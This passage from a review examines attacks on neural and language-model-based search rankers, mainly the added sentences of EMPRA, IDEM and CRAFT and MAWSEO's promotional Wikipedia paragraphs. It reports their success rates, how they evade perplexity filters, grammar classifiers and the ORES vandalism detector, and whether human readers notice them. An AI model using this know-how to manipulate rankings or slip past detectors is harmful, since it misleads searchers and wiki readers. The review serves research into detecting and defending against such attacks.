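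The CRAFT study's comparison again produced lower figures. On queries from MS MARCO, CRAFT's better version moved 44.5% of the upper group into the top ten, compared with 43.5% for EMPRA and 32.1% for IDEM. For passages from the bottom of the list, the shares were 22.2%, 10.7% and 8.3%, respectively. When Bigdeli and colleagues gave the same altered passages to a reranker built on a large language model, only 19.0% of CRAFT's upper group reached the top ten. This newer design was clearly harder to manipulate, but 19.0% is still a high success rate for a single added sentence.

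### Perplexity, grammar and spam scores

Human ratings are slow to collect, so these studies rely much more on software. Perplexity, the most common measure, comes from the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | earlier words) ]

N is the number of words. A perplexity of 35 means that, on average, predicting each word is as hard for the model as choosing among 35 equally likely words. Because the formula averages over the whole passage, a short insertion can be hard to detect. Suppose someone takes a 60-word passage with a perplexity of 35 and adds 12 words that would have a perplexity of 100 on their own. The perplexity of the whole passage rises only to about 42, well within the normal range for web text.

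The next table compares the 2026 human ratings with three automatic measures of the same kinds of text. The classifier was trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. For the grammar score, which comes from the writing tool Grammarly, higher is better. In AttChain, a language model repeatedly rewrites parts of the passage, while PAT adds a short string of words chosen partly for fluency.

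| Text | People suspicious | Classifier suspicious | Perplexity | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25% | 22% | 35 | 83 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 34% | 16% | 53 | 87 |
| EMPRA | 42% | 28% | 35 | 79 |
| IDEM | 45% | 28% | 39 | 80 |
| AttChain | 45% | 34% | 38 | 82 |
| PRADA | 48% | 69% | 126 | 52 |
| Query in front | 53% | 53% | 45 | 75 |
| PAT | 59% | 53% | 50 | 77 |
| Wang and colleagues' word search | 84% | 94% | 115 | 71 |

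The crudest method, the word search, produced text that raters suspected in 84% of judgements and the classifier flagged 94% of the time. People and software agreed less about fluent text. EMPRA's passages had almost exactly the same perplexity as the originals, but people suspected them considerably more often. GPT-4's rewritten passages had a higher perplexity than those with a pasted query, but people suspected them least of all the altered texts. PRADA had by far the worst grammar score, but raters accepted about half of its passages, perhaps because a wrong synonym in the middle of a sentence is easier to miss than a string of fragments at the start.

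A perplexity filter would therefore be a poor substitute for a human reader. It would remove PRADA's passages, which hardly ever reached the top ten, and keep EMPRA's, which reached it far more often.

The classifier was no better at finding fluent additions. It flagged 28% of EMPRA's passages but also 22% of the originals, so a flag was only weak evidence of an attack. This is probably because it had learned to judge grammar, not to recognise attacks. Judging grammar can also miss sentences that are fluent but empty. In the CRAFT study, for example, one of IDEM's additions said, in effect, that people need income tax returns to receive their income tax return. The sentence is circular, but the passage's acceptability score rose from 0.87 to 0.89.

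The automatic measures also give conflicting results. In the CRAFT study, EMPRA's text had a lower average perplexity than the originals (40.0 compared with 45.1), which would normally count as better writing. But the grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in EMPRA's text, at 4.0 per passage compared with 2.2 in the originals. This may be because an added sentence full of words from the passage makes the passage easier to predict, whether or not the sentence is well written. CRAFT's better version matched the originals on grammatical errors and had a perplexity of 42.5.

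Bigdeli and colleagues also ran a 2009 spam detector, which looks at the words a page uses, on 100 passages altered by each of the stronger methods. It flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as unaltered ones. It flagged EMPRA's and AttChain's more often, which the researchers attribute to heavier use of added words. A search company's current systems might catch text that a detector this old misses.

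Software may still be able to detect fluent additions, because none of the detectors in these tests had been given examples of the attacks. Training on examples may help, as it did with Tamber and Lin's classifier for inserted queries. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest two defences but did not test them. One is to train a detector on CRAFT's own output. The other is to compare independently built rankers and flag any document whose position depends too much on a small addition. The large gap between MiniLM and the language-model reranker gives the second idea some support, but unmanipulated documents can also rank differently under two models.

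### From raters to searchers

EMPRA's ratings measure what people notice when strongly prompted, so they don't show that 42% of searchers would notice an added sentence or that 58% would not. The raters had to judge every passage, knew what signs to look for, and in 2026 could review their answers at the end. Someone looking for a fact has no reason to ask whether each result reads as coherent and trustworthy.

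The mix of passages also made raters more suspicious. The 2026 evaluation compared eight altered versions of each of 32 passages with one unaltered version. If each rater saw every version, they read each passage nine times, eight of them with different additions. This repetition makes an added sentence easier to spot. Across the evaluation, raters judged text suspicious 280 times, and 264 of those judgements were about altered text.

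On the web, people who judged text the same way would be wrong far more often when they suspected a result. Suppose one result in 100 contained a sentence from EMPRA and the other 99 were unaltered. If a searcher suspected 42% of the altered results and 25% of the others, only 1.7% of the suspected results would be altered. Most suspicious-looking results would just be badly written, so a searcher would have good reason to ignore the feeling that something was odd.

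But other features of the ratings may have made the added sentences seem more natural than they would in real search results. A passage with one slightly awkward sentence may seem normal beside passages that open with word fragments, so the crude methods in the set may have made EMPRA and IDEM look better. Raters also saw each passage on its own, whereas a searcher sees several results together and can notice when one covers a different subject, even if every sentence in it is fluent.

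In one of CRAFT's failed attempts to raise a passage's rank, the query was about the length of a day on Venus and the passage gave waiting times at American disability offices. The added sentence about Venus was grammatical, but anyone who read the whole passage would have seen that it had nothing to do with the rest. A language model sorted 100 of CRAFT's failures with bottom-ranked passages by cause and attributed 67 to mismatched topics.

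Unlike the raters, searchers may not see the whole passage. When IDEM had a good helper model, it put the added sentence at the very start in about 84% of cases. The sentence also matches the query, so it is a likely candidate for the snippet, with little of the original text around it. Searchers would then not see the awkward join between old and new text until they opened the page, so the added sentence would only have to make sense by itself.

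The 2026 raters could call a passage "suspicious" because it was repetitive, because a phrase was unnatural, or because they thought someone had tampered with it. Only the last reason involves recognizing manipulation, and the scores don't separate it from the others. A searcher who finds a result repetitive will probably just move on to the next one.

In CRAFT's most successful published example, the query was about learning to fill out an income tax return, and the passage covered business expenses for people employed by a religious congregation. Adding one sentence, which advised checking each section of a return carefully, raised the passage from 72nd place to fourth. A searcher could read that sentence in a snippet, find it sensible and click, only to find tax rules for a congregation's employees. They would naturally conclude that the search engine had made a poor match.

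## Readers shown altered Wikipedia articles

The people who rated EMPRA's added sentences saw only short passages. *MAWSEO* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed readers whole articles, laid out like Wikipedia pages, into which software had inserted a paragraph promoting an illegal online pharmacy. Readers distrusted these articles 6% of the time and unaltered articles 8% of the time. Most readers apparently understood what the added paragraph was about, so they hadn't skipped it.

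### Raising an article with one paragraph

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its search engine ranks articles partly by matching words. Adding a paragraph that mentions a drug by name can therefore raise an article in searches for that drug. When the article ranks higher, more readers also see any pharmacy named in the paragraph.

The software, also called MAWSEO, takes existing Wikipedia paragraphs on medical subjects and inserts a pharmacy's name where the grammar allows. It then picks a paragraph that is likely to raise the target article's search rank, get past Wikipedia's vandalism detector, suit the article's subject and fit between two of its paragraphs. In the paper's example, adding a paragraph about the origins of fentanyl moved an article on designer drugs from tenth to fifth in a search for "Fentanyl".

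Lin and colleagues ran these tests on a private wiki, without editing the live site. The private wiki held 123,171 articles copied from Wikipedia and used the same search extension and detector, ORES. The queries were mostly single drug names.

| Outcome of the edit | Articles in the top 20 | Articles from all ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Article rose in rank | 46.4% | 68.4% |
| ORES did not flag the edit | 81.8% | 91.5% |
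| Edit met all the researchers' criteria, including fit | 28.1% | 30.3% |

Articles that started between second and 100th place gained 7.4 places on average. Of those that started between 21st and 100th, about a quarter reached the first page of 20 results.

Much of this gain came from adding a paragraph on the right subject. When the researchers removed the component that selects paragraphs for their effect on rank, 41.7% of the top-20 articles still rose. When they replaced it with keyword stuffing, 53.5% rose and ORES still missed 80.0% of the edits. The paper's introduction describes keyword stuffing as easy for such detectors to catch, which these figures don't support. However, the software was still selecting paragraphs to evade the detector, so cruder stuffing might be caught more often.

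The gains could also differ on the live site. A test on English Wikipedia compared BM25 with a ranker trained on visitors' clicks (Wikimedia Foundation, 2017), and such a ranker went live, according to OpenSource Connections' *OSC partners to improve Wikipedia’s search relevance*. Lin and colleagues call their set-up realistic because it runs the same code as Wikipedia, but a private wiki has no visitors whose clicks could train a ranker, so its search results may have depended more on the text alone.

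### The readers and the articles

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered each $2. They kept 104 responses and discarded 18 that were incomplete, took less than two minutes or included an obviously irrelevant answer. All the participants had read Wikipedia, and 65% read it at least a few times a week.

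Each person read four articles drawn at random from a pool of 105. Thirty of the articles contained a paragraph from MAWSEO and 30 were unaltered. The other 45, which the paper calls the baseline, contained text from three older attacks: HotFlip, Collision and PAT. HotFlip, for example, starts with a string of repeated words and replaces them one at a time to raise the ranker's score, so the result makes little sense.

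Participants said whether they thought each article was trustworthy. Anyone who answered "no" or "sort of" then explained why, said whether the article seemed to contain misinformation, and picked out the paragraphs that made it untrustworthy.

| Kind of article | Articles in the pool | Readings | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30 | 112 | 103 (92%) | 9 (8%) |
| Altered by MAWSEO | 30 | 128 | 120 (94%) | 8 (6%) |
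| Altered by an older attack | 45 | 176 | 44 (25%) | 132 (75%) |

### Detection and false suspicion

Readers distrusted 6% of MAWSEO's articles and 8% of the unaltered ones, so distrust was not a useful sign that a paragraph had been added. Most of those who distrusted a MAWSEO article said they didn't know the medical subject or its slang, and half of the distrusted articles drew no complaint of misinformation.

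If all the readings are treated as independent, the results are compatible with the added paragraph causing a small increase in distrust, up to about 5 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because each person judged four articles and only about four people read each article.

Readers picked out the added paragraph in 3 of the 128 readings, or 2%, compared with 67% for the older attacks. But only readers who had already expressed distrust seem to have been asked to pick out a paragraph, so a reader who found one paragraph odd but trusted the article as a whole would have had no chance to report it. Eight readings ended in distrust, and three correct choices out of eight is a fairly high share.

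The comparison articles make the 94% trust rating much better evidence than it would be alone. The unaltered articles show that 6% distrust is in line with ordinary caution. The same participants rejected three-quarters of the articles altered by older attacks, so they probably weren't clicking through without reading. The Glasgow workshops, which used an altered Wikipedia biography, had neither kind of comparison.

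Lin and colleagues chose the unaltered articles at random from Wikipedia, so the two groups may also have differed in subject, length and quality. If the altered articles happened to be better written, that could have hidden some distrust of the added paragraph. Using the same 30 articles with and without the paragraph would have given a closer match.

As in the EMPRA ratings, the cruder attacks may also have made the fluent text look better by contrast. With random selection, about 90% of participants would have seen at least one of those 45 articles among their four. Testing a separate group with only unaltered articles and articles altered by MAWSEO would show how much this contrast mattered.

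### What it means for promotional text to "reach" a reader

Lin and colleagues report that 87% of the promotional passages in MAWSEO's articles reached readers, compared with 40% in the baseline articles. These figures measure whether readers were aware of the topic, not whether they detected the promotion. After reading an article, participants chose the topics it had covered from four options. One option summarised the promotional passage, for instance that an online store sold a certain drug and that the drug worked against migraine. The researchers counted the passage as having reached any participant who chose that option.

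A reader could choose this answer after remembering only the migraine treatment. Choosing it doesn't show that they remembered the pharmacy's name, recognised an advertisement, believed the claim or wanted to buy anything.

Guessing may account for some of the 87%. One of the four options was obviously irrelevant, and the researchers discarded anyone who chose it, so anyone who ticked every plausible option would have counted as reached. The 40% in the baseline articles gives a rough upper limit on guessing, if the options there sounded equally plausible. Offering a similar option after unaltered articles would have measured guessing directly, but the paper reports no such figure.

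Participants trusted the article in 120 of the 128 readings and chose the promotional topic in 111, so they did both in at least 103, or 80%. Even allowing for guesses, many readers apparently understood what the added paragraph was about and found nothing wrong with the article.

### Vandalism detectors and human reviewers

ORES was a machine-learning service that estimated how likely an edit was to be damaging. Lin and colleagues trained their software against an imitation of its "damaging" model, yet that model still caught more of the edits than any other detector they tried. Two other ORES models missed more than 99% of them, as did ClueBot NG, which removes suspected vandalism automatically, and AVBOT, which uses fixed rules and word lists. One edit that AVBOT caught contained "amazing" and a swear word, both of which matched its word list.

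Among the top-20 articles, ORES also missed between 42% and 65% of the much cruder edits from older attacks, although people distrusted most articles altered in those ways. Readers seem to have been much better than ORES at recognising nonsense, but the comparison is loose because they were tested on different samples.

To imitate moderation, the researchers recruited 30 people who had reviewed an average of 37 Wikipedia edits. They read Wikipedia's rules on reviewing and vandalism, then saw each edit in a view showing the difference between the old and new versions. They accepted 62% of MAWSEO's edits and 4% of those from the older attacks.

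The reviewers refused 38% of MAWSEO's edits or wanted changes to them, about six times the rate at which ordinary readers distrusted the articles. Experience probably helped, but so did seeing exactly which words were new. Reviewers had to judge only those words, while readers had to find one bad paragraph in a whole article. On a live wiki, several people may also check the same edit. If three reviewers each had an independent 38% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 76%.

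The paper doesn't report how often reviewers accepted genuine edits, so the 38% has no baseline like the 8% rate of false suspicion among readers. Reviewers who often reject genuine edits would also reject many promotional ones without recognising them as promotional.

Lin and colleagues built a detector that checks whether neighboring paragraphs connect. The sentence before an insertion usually leads into the paragraph that originally followed it, and the new paragraph breaks that connection even when it concerns the same drug. The detector caught 87.5% of the edits to top-20 articles and 95.1% of those in the wider test, but it also flagged about 18% of legitimate text. If one edit in 100 were promotional, only about 5% of its warnings would be correct, so people would still have to check each one. A copy of ORES retrained on MAWSEO's edits caught fewer edits in both tests (81.7% and 50.5%).

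### Changes to Wikipedia's defences

Wikipedia has since replaced ORES, the system that MAWSEO evaded. The Wikimedia Foundation announced that it would shut down the ORES servers in early 2024. According to the foundation's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, the old models also run on the new system, Lift Wing, alongside newer ones called Revert Risk. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) reports that its model is more accurate than ORES and covers more languages. This improves detection of vandalism in general, but Lin and colleagues tested only the older models, so their evasion rates no longer describe Wikipedia's current protection.

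The Wikimedia Foundation's *Tone Check* describes a newer feature that prompts new editors to reconsider promotional wording before they publish. The foundation found that 56% of newcomers' edits adding new content included at least one word typical of promotional writing. It began a trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*. In the first two weeks, the prompt appeared in 9% of the published new-content edits in the test group. A later foundation status list marks the step of turning the prompt on by default at the partner wikis as complete, and the step for all wikis as still open.

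Tone Check would probably do little against MAWSEO. Editors can decline its prompt to revise their text, so it mainly helps newcomers who want to follow the rules. MAWSEO's paragraphs are also mostly genuine encyclopaedia prose, and the only promotional element may be a business name. A check that flagged a pharmacy's name in the history of a drug would be more relevant than one that looks for enthusiastic adjectives.

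### Reading an article and scanning a results page

Like EMPRA's raters, participants in this study never saw a list of search results, so their answers don't show whether a searcher would find a promoted article out of place. They also knew they would have to judge each article's trustworthiness, so this was a form of prompted noticing, although nobody told them to look for an inserted paragraph.

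In some ways, the participants had a better chance of noticing the alterations than a searcher would. They had the whole article in front of them and questions to answer about it, and the researchers excluded people who rushed. Searchers who opened the same article would probably not notice more.

It is harder to predict whether readers would notice the edit in a search snippet. MAWSEO doesn't change the article's title, so the results page would show part of the edit only if the snippet came from the added paragraph. The pharmacy's name might then appear without the surrounding paragraphs that helped it blend in. There it could stand out more than it did in the article or seem like an ordinary detail.

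Wikipedia's search experiments could lead readers to see snippets from an added paragraph more often. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Hybrid (Semantic + Lexical) Search MVP on Android* describes a limited trial that combines matching by word and by meaning, and shows a snippet from the relevant section or paragraph. In the preferred design, tapping the snippet would take the reader straight to that part of the article. *Can cats see in the dark?*, Wikimedia's description of a conference workshop, describes natural-language search as still in early experimentation.

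## What searchers recognise on an ordinary results page

Ordinary searchers, unlike the people who read MAWSEO's articles, get no hint that they should judge whether a page is trustworthy. Many don't know that a website's owner can influence its rank without paying the search engine. Researchers have surveyed people about what they know of this and, in experiments, have secretly changed the order of results to see what people did.

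### What German internet users know

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means designing a web page to rank higher in the unpaid results. It includes keyword stuffing, but also legitimate work such as making a page load faster. Lewandowski and Schultheiß (2022), in *Public awareness and attitudes towards search engine optimization*, asked 2,012 German internet users about SEO. A market research company ran the survey between January and April 2020, with a sample representative of the German online population aged 16 to 69. About half the participants used a large screen and half a small one, and each received €0.75.

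Each question after the first went only to people who had answered "yes" to the previous one. The table gives each answer as a share of all respondents.

| What respondents knew | Share |
|---|---|
| Website owners can pay Google for a high position | 79% |
| Paid results differ from the others | 42% |
| How advertisements differ, such as by a label | 29.2% |
| Website owners can improve their rank without paying Google | 43% |
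| At least one SEO tactic | 14.5% |
| The term "search engine optimization" | 8.9% |

More people could name a tactic than knew the term, so a survey that asked only about the term would underestimate what people know. Lewandowski and Schultheiß counted "keywords" as a correct tactic but did not report how many people gave that answer. The share who had keyword stuffing in mind must be below 14.5%.

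Among people with a university degree or the school certificate required to enter university, 21% could name a tactic, compared with 7% of the others. Even among people who worked or studied in a related field, such as online marketing, only 36% could. The Glasgow participants, many of them students or university staff, were therefore probably better informed than the average searcher.

### Marking results on a screenshot

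After these questions, everyone read a short explanation of advertising and SEO. Each person then saw two screenshots of Google results. One was a simple page, for "tax return help" or "legal advice", with text advertisements and unpaid results. The other was a more complex page, for "apple iphone" or "samsung galaxy", which also had shopping advertisements, news and a box of facts. Participants first clicked on every result that a website owner could influence by paying Google, and then on every result that SEO could influence. Lewandowski and Schultheiß scored each attempt as follows:

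score = (correct markings − wrong markings) / number of results to mark

Someone who correctly marked four of ten unpaid results and mistakenly marked two advertisements would score (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2. Anyone with more wrong markings than correct ones would score below zero.

People did much better with advertisements than with unpaid results. Lewandowski and Schultheiß put the success rate across all pages at about one in two for advertisements and one in ten for unpaid results. On the simple pages, participants with large screens had an average score of 0.64 for advertisements. Scores were lower on the complex pages, where participants with large screens had a negative average for unpaid results.

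Participants with small screens marked unpaid results more successfully in every task. However, the complex page had eight shopping advertisements on the large screen and only two on the small one, so people with large screens had more chances to mark an advertisement by mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that phone users know more about SEO.

The scores for unpaid results also don't measure whether people can spot a manipulated page. The correct answer was to mark every unpaid result, whether or not its owner had done any SEO, since SEO could have influenced any of them. If one of ten unpaid results was a stuffed page, a person who recognised it and marked only that page would score 0.1, while a person who marked all ten without reading them would score 1. Optimisation also isn't a fault in itself, because an optimised page may be the best answer to the query. Lewandowski and Schultheiß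 note that people usually can't detect SEO by examining a page, except in crude cases such as a fixed density of keywords.

After reading the explanation, most respondents (59.2%) thought SEO had a strong or very strong influence on rankings. Three-quarters expected it to have at least moderate positive effects, and 68.4% expected at least moderate negative ones. When the researchers asked those who expected large negative effects to describe them, 32% of the 320 people who replied mentioned manipulation with bad intentions. The idea of a manipulated result is therefore easy to suggest to people.

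Many people also miss advertisements, which should be easier to recognise than stuffed pages because they carry a label. For *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues tested 1,000 German internet users in December 2013.

| Task in the 2013 survey | Share who marked everything correctly |
|---|---|
| Mark the advertisements on a page with blurred text | 25.8% |
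| Mark the advertisements on a page about taxes | 35.0% |
| Mark the advertisements on a page about the designer Vivienne Westwood | 15.8% |
| Mark the unpaid results for "buy glasses" | 19.0% |
| Mark the unpaid results for "buy laptop" | 7.6% |

The test was strict, since one missed advertisement counted as a failure. More people made partial mistakes than complete ones. On the tax page, 18% marked at least one unpaid result as an advertisement, but fewer than 1% marked every result. On the blurred page, people could see only the layout, yet a quarter still found every advertisement. Position and shading evidently helped them, but a keyword-stuffed page has neither clue because it looks like any other unpaid result.

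About 91% of people rated their own search skills as good or very good, but success in the first three tasks did not differ significantly by self-rating. Knowledge didn't clearly improve between the two surveys. The share who knew that website owners could pay for a high position rose from 73% to 79%, but the share who could explain how advertisements differ fell from 34% to 29%.

### Results in the wrong order

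The eye-tracking experiment by Pan and colleagues came closer than surveys can to showing what people do when a bad result appears in a real search. Each student did ten search tasks with Google's results in normal order, with the first two swapped, or in reverse order.

Several of the same researchers describe an experiment with the same three conditions in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). The students typed their own queries into Google. Software between the browser and Google then changed the order of the results and removed the advertisements, while keeping the page looking genuine. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected manipulation.

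The experiment had only 22 participants, and the eye-tracker produced usable data for 16 of them. Ten of those 16 saw altered results. Finding no suspicion among ten people is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, by the formula applied to the Glasgow workshops. For the five who saw the completely reversed page, the limit is 45%. Joachims and colleagues don't give the wording of their question.

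Nobody suspected that the results had been rearranged, but the students with reversed results looked at more of them before choosing. The results they clicked had an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal order, and they clicked 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. They were apparently reacting to the poor quality of the top results.

The extra effort by students who saw reversed results only partly made up for the worse order. Other people had ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked, with 1 as the best. When students clicked on one of the first five positions, the results they chose had an average rank of 3.27 in the reversed group and 2.67 in the other two groups.

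When students clicked only one of the top two results, they also tended to choose the first, even if the judges had rated it worse. In the normal order, they chose the first result in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges had rated it better, and in 5 of the 7 where they had rated it worse. With the top two swapped, students chose the first result in 10 of the 17 cases where it was the worse one.

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated Pan and colleagues' experiment in 2016, and the results matched only in part. Position again affected what people looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had the stronger influence on what they clicked. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was second, and about half even when it was tenth.

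Position still had some effect. In the normal order, nobody clicked any of the last five results. When the same results appeared in the top five places, each received up to 10% of first clicks.

Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that searchers may have become more skilled since 2007, or that their participants, who mostly studied library and information science or related subjects, were unusually good at searching. The way relevance was judged may also have contributed, since participants rated each result themselves straight after the task, whereas Pan and colleagues used five outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues consider their method more valid, but people may give high ratings to results they have just chosen, which would make relevance seem more important than it was.

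### One-sided results and changed opinions

The largest experiments on altered rankings measured opinions instead of clicks. Epstein and Robertson published them in 2015, and Epstein (2023) included the paper in his testimony to a US Senate committee. In the main American experiment, 2,100 people used a mock search engine to learn about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in an earlier Australian election. The order of the results favoured Gillard for one group and Abbott for another, and a third group served as a control.

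Of the 1,400 people shown biased results, 701 preferred the candidate their results favoured before searching, and 961 did afterwards. Epstein and Robertson report this as a 37.1% increase, dividing the 260 additional supporters by the original 701. As a share of all 1,400, support rose from 50% to 69%, or about 19 percentage points.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method for three other subjects: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the subject. Participants had up to 15 minutes to search 30 real web pages, which reviewers had rated by the side each page took. The table uses the 2015 paper's measure of change throughout.

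| Subject | People with biased results | Increase in support for the favoured side | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, one US city | 68 | 36.7% | 0% |
| Australian election, whole US | 1,400 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| Indian election of 2014 | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Fracking | 286 | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 17.8% | 28.6% |

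The 2024 paper is presented as a close replication, and the effect appeared with all three new subjects. But Epstein led both studies, so the results are not an independent check, and the newer data come from March 2016, so they don't show how people search today. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) extends the method to the order of YouTube videos and reports a 51.5% increase in its first experiment.

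The effect was much weaker in India, where the researchers recruited undecided voters during a real campaign. These voters already knew the candidates well. On a more detailed scale of voting intentions, biased results produced significant differences for two of the three candidates but not for Narendra Modi. In the American experiment, too, the increase was 19.3% among people who knew the candidates well, compared with 38.7% among those who didn't. None of these experiments shows how long the changes last.

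How many participants noticed the bias depended heavily on how the researchers arranged the results. In both American experiments on the Australian election, the researchers disguised the bias by placing one result that favoured the other candidate in third or fourth position, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Search engine manipulation effect*. Epstein and Li did not disguise the bias, and between 29% and 50% of their participants noticed it. One contrary result near the top may be enough to make a one-sided list look normal, though the experiments also differed in their subjects.

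The rates also depend on what participants are asked. Epstein and Li asked whether anything in the experiment had bothered them, and those who answered "yes" could explain why. They avoided asking about bias directly because leading questions inflate the figures. Their measure is therefore closer to unprompted noticing than the repeated questions in Glasgow. It probably misses people who noticed that the results favoured one side but weren't bothered by it, as The Daily Dot pointed out about the 2015 study.

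These percentages don't apply directly to keyword injection. Epstein and his colleagues changed the order of genuine pages but not their wording, so participants could detect the bias only by comparing several results. A keyword-stuffed page may contain odd wording that searchers can spot at a glance, even if the other results are good.

Noticing the bias did not clearly protect people from its effect. In the main American experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the 1,280 who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may strengthen the effect, because people trust the order so much that they take the bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the Americans who noticed runs from 32% to 58% and includes the whole interval for those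 who didn't, 33% to 40%, and in India only ten people noticed.

We also can't predict from these figures what a warning would do. People who noticed the bias may have read the results more carefully, which could also have exposed them to more of the favoured candidate's arguments. To test a warning, researchers have to show it to randomly chosen people. Epstein and Robertson (2016) later studied ways to suppress the effect in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*.

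### Titles and snippets that attract clicks

Searchers may take an injected query word as a reason to click. *Search results viewing behavior vis a vis relevance criteria* reports a laboratory experiment in which people explained their choices while reviewing a record of their own eye movements. They most often cited the particular source and whether the result was on topic. A query word in a title suggests that the page is on topic, so injecting one could make an unsuitable page look more relevant. A prompt word such as "true" would not have this effect.

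Schultheiß and colleagues' study also suggests that an appealing snippet is valuable. Participants rated each snippet from 0 to 100 and then rated the page behind it. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, so snippets were normally a reliable guide to the pages. Participants clicked mainly on snippets they considered relevant. Someone who injects query words into a page could exploit this habit, because the added words can raise the page's rank and make its snippet look like a good match.

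Joachims and colleagues found signs that snippets sometimes mislead people. When a student clicked on several results, the researchers compared later choices with earlier ones. Judges who saw only the titles and snippets preferred the later choice in 47% of cases, about what chance would produce. Judges who saw the full pages preferred it in 64%. The difference was not statistically significant, but one plausible explanation is that students clicked on a promising snippet, found a disappointing page and went back to choose a better one.

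A high rank may also make a page seem more credible. Schultheiß and colleagues cite earlier research in which people treated rank as a sign of credibility. Lewandowski and Schultheiß cite a European survey in which 78% of respondents trusted their search engine to show the most relevant results. Keyword injection could therefore make a page more believable simply by moving it up the list.

None of these studies added query words to a title or snippet, so the size of the effect remains unknown. An experiment could measure it by showing two groups the same results in the same order and adding the query words to one result for only one group. The researchers would then compare how often each group clicked that result, how credible they found it and whether anyone remarked on the wording. Keeping the order fixed would separate the effect of the words from the effect of a higher rank.

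### Harm without suspicion

Searchers can miss a manipulated result without being harmed by it, so a low rate of suspicion doesn't show that many were harmed. Someone looking for the safe dose of Tylenol might skip Helen Keaney's biography because it was obviously irrelevant, without wondering how it got there. That person would not count as having noticed the manipulation, but would have lost only a moment. People can work around even a badly ordered list, as the clicks on Schultheiß and colleagues' reversed pages show.

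People who notice a problem may still be influenced by it. In Epstein and Li's three experiments, opinions changed most on fracking, the subject on which the most people noticed the bias, and least on the subject on which the fewest noticed it. Three subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and the pages on fracking may have been more one-sided, which would make the bias easier to see and more persuasive.

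A stuffed page can also do harm when nobody clicks on it, because it pushes better pages down. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied the position of the result that people needed. When it was low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website. Moving a good result down by one place would probably do much less harm, but if several owners stuffed their pages for the same query, the harm could add up without any single result looking suspicious.
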